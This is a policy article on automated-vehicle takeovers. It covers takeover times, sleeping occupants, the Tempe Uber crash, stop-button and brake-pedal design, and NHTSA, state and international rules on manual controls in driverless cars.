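*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest collection of results, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. People were one second faster on their second takeover, so someone facing their first real emergency may be slower than these averages.

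The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover times partly reflect how rushed they are. Nearly all the experiments also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. These drivers were probably mostly professional testers, whose job was to watch the road. Liang and colleagues also warn against designing for the average, because a minority of people take much longer. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

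Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of a takeover in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 through a simulated automated drive on a German motorway at 120 km/h. Some participants watched the road, some read articles on a tablet and others played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent of people had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the ADS within 7 to 8 seconds.

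But 12 to 15 seconds passed before the participants had checked a mirror and the speedometer, so some were driving for several seconds before they knew what was beside them. Their checks came up to five seconds later than those of people who had been driving manually all along. Even participants who had been watching the road reacted more slowly than the manual drivers.

The table converts these times, and two from the sleep experiments described below, into the distance a car covers at a steady speed.

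| Takeover | Time | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 36 m | 85 m |
| Highly distracted driver switches off the ADS | 8 seconds | 107 m | 250 m |
| Highly distracted driver has checked mirror and speedometer | 15 seconds | 201 m | 469 m |
| Average in a nap experiment with a 30-second limit | 16.4 seconds | 220 m | 513 m |
| Average after a nap, with no time pressure | 90 seconds | 1.2 km | 2.8 km |

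Braking hard on a dry road would add about 11 metres at 30 mph and 61 metres at 70 mph. An ADS that has detected the problem can shorten these distances by slowing down while it waits for the driver. But if a child runs out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the car will reach that point in a second and a half. Only the software, or someone already watching the road with a foot near the brake, could react in time.

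### What happens just after a takeover

Wang and Zhou (2026) provide the best recent evidence from real roads in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 driver assistance. They analyzed the 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following the car in front, excluding planned turns and stops at red lights.

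In 2,031 of these cases, the car was catching up with the one ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

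The result shows that the danger often gets worse before the driver's braking takes effect, even when the driver chose when to intervene. We can't conclude that 78.5 percent of the takeovers did harm, because the gap was already closing and would have kept closing briefly whether the driver or the car was braking. Nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it alone.

### Waking up behind the wheel

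In an online study by Tomzig, Edelmann and colleagues, *The potential of napping in automated driving*, 40 percent of participants intended to sleep in a self-driving car. Wörle and Metz mention videos of people already sleeping at the wheel of Level 2 cars on real roads, even though these cars require the driver's attention.

People who have just woken up feel groggy for a while, which researchers call sleep inertia. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* reports that this grogginess slows reactions and impairs decisions and driving. Some studies found that it wore off within minutes, while others found effects lasting up to two hours.

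Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, tested 24 people in a simulator in the evening, after asking them to sleep no more than four hours the previous night. Participants lay in a reclined seat and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap. The car then raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds to take over. They took 16.4 seconds on average, though this figure seems to include drives in which people were already awake when the alarm sounded. The road was straight and had no other traffic, which made the task easier.

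Participants who woke from anything deeper than light sleep had a faster heartbeat afterwards, but their brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep. A system that measured drivers' alertness by heart rate could therefore classify a stressed, groggy person as alert.

In aviation, naps are commonly limited to 40 minutes to keep pilots from falling into deep sleep. *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator experiment to check whether such a limit would work for drivers. Longer naps led to slower takeovers but not to more driving errors. Errors were instead predicted by how deeply people had been sleeping, which a timer can't measure.

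People take much longer when they are not under time pressure. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), nine people completed a total of 33 simulator drives and took over whenever they felt ready. They took a minute and a half on average after a nap, and about three and a half minutes at most.

Part of the difference between 16 seconds and 90 is that one group had a deadline. But a driver who has just woken can evidently press the button to take over long before they are fit to drive. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, woke 31 drivers and had them take over about 15 seconds later. The drivers made more errors than when they were alert. They were very poor at staying in their lane for the first three minutes and had trouble keeping a steady speed for at least ten.

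Pilots have also had trouble taking over soon after waking. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap, and the incident that followed injured several passengers. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after waking before returning to duty.

A Level 3 car sounds an alarm when the driver's eyes close. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute found that a person resting with closed eyes is ready to take over in about ten seconds, while a sleeper needs at least two minutes. Today's cars can't reliably tell resting from sleeping. The researchers are training software to do so from posture and small movements, so that drivers could be allowed to rest but not sleep.

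### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Staying awake isn't enough if the person has stopped paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

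The person who remains has to watch for rare faults, but Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Their skills also fade without practice. When they have to step in, they lack the detailed picture of the situation that someone in continuous control builds up. She noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a car passenger who looks up from a book has only seconds.

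Bainbridge also argued that if a computer does a job because it decides better than a person can, the person has no good way to check whether a surprising decision is a mistake. She called such checking an "impossible task". A passenger faces it whenever a driverless car stops for no visible reason, as a car with a good map might do where a stop sign has fallen down.

Some employees quickly stopped paying attention when Google let them use its self-driving cars for the motorway part of their commute in 2012, even though it had told them to watch the road the whole time. According to the California Assembly's transportation committee, cameras recorded some people relaxing completely and others turning away to look for a phone charger. Google concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see that it works". Waymo, which grew out of that project, has said it won't offer Level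 3 cars because their drivers might fall asleep.

The committee also cited a Virginia Tech experiment in which 12 people spent three hours on a test track in cars that steered and braked for them. The researchers supplied food, reading material and DVDs, and the drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time.

Watching a car drive itself can also make people drowsy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that, after their usual amount of sleep, people who supervised a self-driving car felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and dozed off more often than people who drove. *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, from the German insurers' group UDV, recommends that a Level 3 drive last no more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do. Giving the driver something interesting to do would help them stay awake, but it would also slow their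 takeover.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid safety operator was behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

The car was doing 45 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept tracking her but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

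At 45 mph, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped in roughly half that distance. By the last second, the car was too close to stop even if the brakes had been applied immediately. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The car had been in self-driving mode for only 19 minutes, well short of Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Bainbridge had also warned that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and designed its own system not to brake hard in an emergency. It relied on the operator to brake, although the operator was poorly prepared to react that quickly.

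Supporters of human override can reply that Uber supervised its operators badly, and the NTSB agreed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might well have saved Herzberg's life. But families won't organise themselves into crews to monitor their cars, and if a paid operator stopped watching within 20 minutes, a passenger is unlikely to do better. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, without human help.

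### What follows from the sleeping passenger?

Since passengers fall asleep and machines make mistakes, some people conclude that somebody must stay awake, ready to correct the car. Others conclude that a car that lets people sleep has to be safe without their help.

Whether an occupant can sleep depends on what the car requires of them. At Levels 2 and 3, the design relies on a person, who must stay available. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, so a car that needs its passenger to prevent crashes isn't Level 4. The same distinction applies to occupants who can't drive for other reasons.

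| Occupant | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | Unfit to supervise | Unfit to take over | Can ride as a passenger |
| Suddenly ill | Nobody may be watching the road | May not answer a takeover request | The car keeps driving safely, but the person may need help |
| Unable to drive because of a disability | Needs someone else to drive | Needs someone else ready to take over | Can ride alone if the car is accessible |
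| Child travelling alone | Can't use the car | Can't use the car | Can ride, but may need an adult if the trip ends early |

Requiring Level 4 passengers to stay awake would add little safety, because people are bad at watching reliable machines. It would also lose major benefits. A car that needs a sober, alert adult can't take a drunk person home or give a blind person more independence. Much of Waymo's safety benefit also comes late at night, when many passengers are tired or have been drinking.

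Robotaxis also drive many of their miles empty, so their software has to keep pedestrians and other drivers safe with no occupant to correct it. If the software does that well enough in an empty car, a sleeping passenger doesn't make the car more dangerous to people outside it.

A Level 4 car can't depend on a passenger taking over to be safe, because the passenger may be asleep. An alert passenger who can intervene might still make the car safer, depending on how often passengers would intervene correctly.

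The owner of a private Level 4 car may also need to drive the last part of the trip. Because this handover is planned, the car can wake the owner early. To allow ten minutes for grogginess to pass, a car doing 70 mph would have to wake the owner nearly 12 miles before the end of the motorway section. If the owner still wasn't ready, the car would need to stop somewhere safe, preferably a rest area rather than the hard shoulder.

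### What does the law say about sleeping?

The law in most places follows the same division. A person who sleeps while using a Level 2 system is still the driver and can face charges such as careless or reckless driving. California also bans devices that defeat a car's driver monitoring, such as weights hung on the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

At Level 3, Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from the road, but they can't sleep because they must be alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals or when it is obvious that they should. UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 motorway systems, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available, for example by detecting blinks or head movements. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency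 stop. Ten seconds is enough for someone reading email, but Kuehn's distracted drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to check their surroundings.

Driverless cars don't need anyone inside to be awake. Germany has allowed them in approved areas since 2021, provided a technical supervisor can deactivate them from outside. Florida treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while it is switched on, whether or not anyone is inside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, distinguishes between cars with a "user-in-charge", who must be able to take over, and cars that carry only passengers.

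The law is less clear for drunk owners of dual-mode cars. In many American states, a person can be guilty of drink-driving if they have "actual physical control" of a car, even without moving it. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi plainly doesn't have that control, but someone at the wheel of their own Level 4 car might, depending on the state, because they could start driving at any moment.

### When does a takeover do more good than harm?

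Giving occupants the power to take over helps only if they prevent more crashes than they cause:

**F × c > M × h**

F is the number of failures per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and c is the share of these that occupants correct in time. M is the number of times per million miles that an occupant takes over by mistake when the ADS was handling the situation, and h is the share of these takeovers that cause a crash. If the crashes on one side are more serious, each side should also be multiplied by its average harm per crash.

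The values below are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumption that occupants trust the ADS more as it improves, so they intervene by mistake less often but also pay less attention.

| Per million miles | Early system | Better system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (F) | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share that occupants correct (c) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Crashes prevented (F × c) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
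| Mistaken interventions (M) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Share that cause a crash (h) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Crashes caused (M × h) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effect of takeover | 2.5 fewer crashes | 0.1 fewer | 0.15 more |

Takeover is clearly worth having in the early system but does more harm than good in the mature one. Even if occupants corrected 30 percent of the mature system's failures, they would prevent 0.15 crashes and cause 0.2. But if only one mistaken intervention in a thousand caused a crash, takeover would help even in the mature system. The answer depends heavily on h, which nobody seems to have measured for ordinary passengers.

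Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including those that other drivers cause, so passengers could not prevent more than that by taking over. If passengers with a steering wheel and brakes could have prevented a tenth of these crashes, they would have avoided one every 15 million miles. A tenth may be too high, because in many of these crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind, and many of the cars were empty. If passengers also made 20 mistaken interventions per million miles, letting them take over would reduce injury crashes only if fewer than one in 300 of those mistakes injured somebody.

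This calculation leaves out failures that don't injure anyone, such as getting stuck in a flood, where a takeover might spare the passenger a long wait. It also holds only if the failure rate stays low. A bad software update could raise F overnight across a whole fleet, after passengers had lost the habit of watching.

Trained test drivers can prevent crashes. In 2020 Waymo published simulations of what would have happened if its test drivers around Phoenix hadn't taken over. According to the simulations, their takeovers prevented 29 collisions, most of them minor, over 6.1 million miles driven mostly in 2019. That is almost five per million miles, more than in the early system above, but these drivers were professionals supervising software much less mature than today's.

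Takeovers can also cause crashes. In October 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car moving into his lane, took over and changed lanes to avoid it. He hit and injured a motorcyclist who was coming up beside him. Waymo said its simulations showed that the software would have avoided the collision. The driver was trained and paying attention, but he hadn't noticed the motorcyclist.

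There seems to be no published count of how often such mistakes happen, or of how many takeovers are unnecessary. Wang and Zhou modelled how a human driver would have followed the car in front, and found that people were more likely to take over when the assistance let the gap close more alarmingly than the modelled driver would have. Some of those people may have prevented a crash, while others may have taken over from a system that was about to brake, but later than they would have.

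## Which controls should a driverless car keep?

A robotaxi should at least have a stop command that works without a phone signal, and a backup that can stop the car if the automated driving system fails. A steering wheel makes more sense in a private car, because the owner may sometimes need to drive. American regulators haven't settled which controls either kind of car should have. NHTSA has proposed letting manufacturers leave out the brake pedal, but it hasn't decided what passengers should have instead.

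### Five designs compared

The table assumes a Level 4 or 5 car, which must be able to stop safely by itself whatever controls it has.

| Design | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it can fix | How people can misuse it | If the ADS or its connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel and pedals | A person in the driver's seat who is awake, sober and able to drive | Two or three seconds if they are watching the road, much longer if not | A wrong turn, a flooded lane, a stranded car | A drunk or untrained passenger starts driving | The person can still drive, unless the fault affects the controls too |
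| Independent brake only | Anyone awake who can reach it | About a second for someone already watching | A car that moves when it should stay still | Braking hard in fast traffic, by mistake or as a prank | The car still brakes, but perhaps with nothing steering it |
| Stop command | Anyone awake, including a child or a blind person | Braking can start at once, but pulling over may take a minute | A fire, a fight, an illness, a car heading for trouble | Ordering needless stops in bad places | An on-board button needs no connection, but it needs a backup if the ADS fails |
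| Remote assistance only | Company staff, whom passengers can call | Seconds to minutes | A confused or stranded car | Staff give wrong advice, or a hacker poses as staff | Staff can't help without a connection, so the car must stop by itself |
| No override | Nobody | Never | Nothing that the ADS doesn't correct by itself | Passengers have nothing to misuse | A backup system has to stop the car |

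Only the steering wheel lets a passenger choose where the car goes, as Knudsen needed to do in the Atlanta flood. It is also useful for moving a broken-down car out of an ambulance's way. A robotaxi company can send staff to do that, but a private owner may have no one to send. But a drunk passenger could also use the wheel to take over from a machine that was driving well. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by locking the wheel until the car has stopped. Passengers could then still move a stranded car but could not swerve in an emergency, which few would do well anyway.

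An independent brake is easier to use than a full set of controls. It would help in a case like that of the Waymo that lost sight of a police officer and moved off too soon, but passengers couldn't use it to drive out of a flood. Remote assistance can help even when the car is empty, though staff usually can't respond quickly enough to prevent a crash.

Leaving out the override would prevent passengers from misusing it, as an engineer might argue, but it would also leave them unable to stop the car in an emergency. Even an ADS that drives perfectly may not detect that a passenger is choking. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, lists a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers and a collapsing bridge as reasons to stop. Better driving software wouldn't prevent any of these.

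### How a brake differs from a stop button

In most ordinary cars, the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels, so the driver can slow the car even if its computers have failed. A stop button normally sends a message to the automated driving system (ADS), which picks a place to stop, steers there and applies the brakes. If the ADS has frozen, pressing the button may do nothing.

Suppose a passenger in a car doing 30 mph notices a flood 60 metres ahead and takes one second to react. An independent brake would stop the car after about 25 metres. A stop button would stop it after about 43 metres, still short of the water, if the ADS braked gently in its lane. But if the ADS didn't recognise the flood and chose to stop in a parking space 100 metres ahead, the car would drive into the water on the way there.

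An independent brake has its own weaknesses. The passenger may not have noticed a lorry close behind, or that the car will stop on a railway crossing. The car also needs steering while it slows down. If it braked hard from 70 mph on a motorway bend with a one-kilometre radius, with its wheels pointing straight ahead, it would drift nearly two metres off its path, far enough to enter the next lane.

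A manufacturer could combine the two. The button would first signal the ADS to stop the car, and if the ADS didn't confirm within half a second, a separate controller would brake and keep the car in its lane. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 7 metres during that delay. A Level 4 car already needs some way to stop after its main computer fails, so connecting a button to that backup should add little to the cost.

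The button must also work without the internet. Smiley's *Going in circles* discusses a Waymo that kept circling while the stop buttons in the car and the phone app reportedly didn't work. She argues that a poor connection might excuse the app's failure but not that of the buttons in the car, which should have a wired or local wireless link. Her personal blog post is weak evidence of how often Waymo's buttons fail, but her design advice is sound.

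### What should happen after a passenger presses stop?

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that the car first look for a place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If none is immediately available, the car should stop in its lane and stay there until someone such as the fleet operator allows it to continue. It should be able to stay stopped even if it loses power. The consortium also suggests that the car start slowing down at once, or announce that it is about to stop, because a frightened passenger who got no response might try to jump out.

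That procedure makes sense for a moving car, but one that has already stopped for a school bus should simply stay where it is.

A later industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends giving passengers some way to intervene in what they believe is an emergency, partly to build public trust. According to WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles*, the group's guidance for company fleets covers an emergency stop, which brings the car to a controlled halt, and an emergency call to the company's staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. A company can follow the guidance by offering either feature or both. If it offered only the call, passengers would have no way to stop the car if the connection failed or the staff were busy.

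ANSI (2020), the American standards body, quoted AVSC's director, Edward Straub, comparing these features to the buttons in a lift. People in a lift know that they don't control it, but that they can stop it and ask for help. The comparison explains the idea well, but it makes stopping seem safer than it is, because a car that stops on a motorway could be hit by a lorry from behind, and a stopped lift is unlikely to be hit by anything.

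Needless stops could become common in a large fleet. Suppose passengers on one ride in 1,000 press the emergency button without good reason, and one in 20 of those cars has nowhere safe to pull over. At 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's rate in June, passengers would cause 25 needless stops in traffic a week.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests discouraging misuse with warning labels or a button that takes two movements, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. But a person with limited use of their hands may not manage two movements, and the consortium acknowledges that designers need to consider accessibility. A company could instead offer an easy button that tells the car to pull over at the next good place and a covered one that triggers an emergency stop, with a voice command for passengers who can't open the cover.

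Children travelling alone raise a similar problem. An eight-year-old frightened by a wasp might press the button. With a stop command, the ADS would still check the traffic and choose a place to stop, so the mistake would probably only delay the trip. With an independent brake, the child could stop the car abruptly on a fast road. This is a good reason to prefer the stop command in any car that carries people who can't drive.

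### What has NHTSA proposed?

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing Standard 135, the federal rule on car brakes. The current version, from 1995, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under the proposal, only vehicles with manual driving controls would need them. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, self-driving cars that people can also drive would still have to meet all the existing requirements, including the brake pedal.

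NHTSA had only begun the rulemaking process when many reports, such as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), gave the impression that it had already made the change. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for public comments from 27 July to 26 August, and it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The old requirement applies until a final rule takes effect, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out.

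Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives one argument for removing the pedal: a passenger could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS. That could happen, though nobody seems to have published figures on how often it does.

Cars without pedals would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. In tests, engineers would measure that distance from when the automated driving system sends the braking command, rather than from when a foot presses the pedal. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat so that passengers could decide whether to use the car. Systems inside the car would also have to be able to apply the brakes without a signal from outside, so a lost connection wouldn't leave the car without brakes.

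However, the proposal doesn't require a control that passengers can use. Sidley quotes a footnote in which NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to tell the car to stop or how the ADS should respond. For now, the agency plans to rely on its power to investigate and recall unsafe vehicles, which mostly lets it act after a problem has appeared, though it may set performance standards later. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road. Those rules could cover how a car responds to a stop command.

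The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, or AAMVA (2026), asked NHTSA not to remove the pedal requirement until it has decided how passengers will stop the car. AAMVA, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada, also wants to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews to use. In Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era*, Shaun Kildare of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety similarly calls for "a mechanism to say, 'I want off of this ride'" before manufacturers take controls away.

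AAMVA is right that NHTSA should set a standard for stop buttons before it allows cars without pedals. Otherwise, manufacturers may build thousands of cars with incompatible stop buttons, or with none. AAMVA's case for keeping the brake pedal is weaker, because a firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking a fire station needs to switch it off and move it, and a brake pedal alone wouldn't let them do either.

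### Could the steering wheel go next?

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, questioned in a television interview on 9 July whether driverless cars should still need manual controls (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). His remark wasn't a formal proposal. Axios had written shortly before that steering wheels were still required but could be next to go.

Some federal rules on other equipment mention the steering wheel. One requires turn signals that cancel when the driver turns the wheel back. NHTSA therefore has to change several standards before manufacturers can freely sell cars without controls. It has already proposed changes to the rules on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and defrosters.

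NHTSA's other recent changes removed obsolete text and didn't make the steering wheel optional. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency published 14 final rules on 3 June, one of which affected the standard on how far a crash may push the steering column towards the driver.

### Zoox got an exemption, but Tesla didn't ask for one

Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA can challenge the certification afterwards. In 2022 Zoox certified its robotaxi, which can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA disagreed, because in its view the standards required hand and foot controls, mirrors and wipers. In a later letter to the agency, Zoox acknowledged that view but maintained that it had certified the car in good faith. It then asked for an exemption.

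NHTSA first let Zoox use the cars for demonstrations. According to its permission letter, remote staff would monitor the cars, and people inside could speak to the supervision centre at any time. In August 2025 Zoox applied to run a commercial service. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains that the car has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to have a human driver.

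NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight safety standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency accepted that following those standards would stop Zoox from selling a car at least as safe as one that met them all. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) called the approval a first. NHTSA can still decide, through separate authorisations, how far Zoox may expand as its software improves.

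Zoox had asked to build up to 2,500 cars a year, which explains the total in Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. At the time, it had only 105 on public roads, and it had recently recalled all of them to update their software after one struggled to drive through heavy smoke. A passenger in that situation might well want to stop the car, but would need it to stop away from the fire.

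Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September without applying for an exemption, the approach that Zoox gave up. NHTSA immediately opened an inquiry. Tesla insists that the federal rules on manual controls don't apply to the car (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*).

On 10 September the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath. It asked how a car without pedals could meet a standard that requires a "foot control" for the brakes, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole answer confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), so the public can't judge its legal argument.

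If NHTSA rejects that argument, Tesla might have to recall the cars, apply for an exemption or wait for the new brake rule. That rule would help only with the brakes, and the agency has also asked about mirrors and turn signals. Even if Tesla wins on every point, a Cybercab passenger may still be unable to stop the car quickly.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would add

The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have settled the question NHTSA left open. It called for both a stop command and a safe way out of the car. Stopping alone does little for a passenger who needs to escape if the car is beside fast traffic or its doors stay locked.

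The bill would also make it easier to sell cars without manual controls by raising the number of exempt cars each manufacturer may build from 2,500 a year to 90,000. At that scale, a vague standard for the stop command would affect far more people than it would with Zoox's 105 cars. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough for the road.

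A House panel advanced the bill in February, but no version appears to have become law by early December. At the end of June, Sidley said Congress was still considering legislation on driverless cars. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The bill's sponsors could reintroduce it with or without the passenger's stop command, so manufacturers can't treat the January wording as settled.

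### Bills that would require a human on board

Colorado's HB26-1286 and the Iowa bills instead call for a human in the vehicle who could take over. The Colorado bill applies to commercial vehicles, while the Iowa bills also cover cars. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill on lorries in 2025.

Unions such as the Teamsters, which represents many American lorry drivers, want to protect jobs and argue that a trained person can deal with emergencies. People have raised the same concerns about robotaxis. Collins (2026) reports in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that a bill to allow driverless cars in Washington, D.C., stalled in committee in November 2026, where council members and activists debated job losses and public safety. Chenoweth (2026) found in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write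 rules* that driverless lorries have met public resistance and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service.

The industry replies that paying someone to sit in every vehicle would remove much of the reason to automate it. American rules generally let a lorry driver drive for at most 11 hours, or 660 miles at 60 mph, before taking 10 hours off. A driverless lorry running for 20 hours a day at the same speed would cover 1,200 miles. If the person on board still counted as the driver, the lorry might have to stop after 660.

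A worker on board a driverless lorry would be most useful after something has gone wrong, when they could put out warning triangles, check the load or talk to the police. They would probably be much less useful for catching sudden software mistakes, because even paid operators stop watching reliable machines. A state that mainly wants to help lorry drivers could pay for retraining or tax driverless lorries, rather than use a weak safety argument to require a worker on board. If it wants people who can rescue stranded vehicles, it could require companies to keep staff close enough to reach a vehicle within a set time.

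### Rules in other places

Most governments that allow self-driving cars distinguish between cars with someone in the driver's seat and cars without a driver.

| Place | With a person in the driver's seat | With no driver |
|---|---|---|
| California | The person must be able to take over with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel | The company must be able to talk with passengers through a two-way link |
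| United Kingdom | A "user-in-charge" must be able to take over | A licensed operator must oversee the trip |
| Germany | The driver must be able to override the ADS or switch it off at any time | A technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the ADS from outside |
| European Union | UN rules on driver override apply to Level 3 motorway systems | Passengers must be able to request a safe stop |
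| China | In Shenzhen, Level 3 and 4 cars generally need manual controls and a driver | National guidance for fully automated taxis calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three cars |

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. They require cars to let passengers request a minimal risk manoeuvre and get out once the car has stopped. The British law instead puts the main responsibility on the operator, though detailed requirements could add a passenger control.

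China's guidance is unusual because it limits how many cars one remote worker may supervise. The limit of three makes long queues for help less likely in a power cut, but it is expensive, since a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 workers on duty at once. Shenzhen's rules allow fully automated cars to have no manual controls, but these cars may travel without a driver only in areas that the police have approved.

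Since July 2026, California has also let emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. This override, which passengers don't have, can protect people outside the car. A passenger who knows only about their own trip couldn't do that for a whole neighbourhood.

A new European rule requires a camera that watches the driver's face, because a human still has to drive the car. Morrison's remarks about the steering wheel concerned cars that no human will drive. Popa calls the two positions opposite answers to the same question, but they apply to different cars, so a government could sensibly adopt both.

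International rules have moved away from requiring human control in every car. Many countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, belong to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was written on the assumption that every vehicle had a driver. A 2016 amendment allowed automated functions that a driver could override or switch off. Another, in force since 2022, lets countries count an automated driving system as meeting the requirement for a driver if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules.

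Laws that require a human override may still let the car refuse a dangerous instruction. Under UN Regulation 157, the driver of a Level 3 car must normally be able to take over by steering or braking, though the car should ignore an accidental nudge of the wheel. The car may also weaken or block the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. In Germany, a driverless car must check any manoeuvre its remote supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the car must refuse and stop safely.
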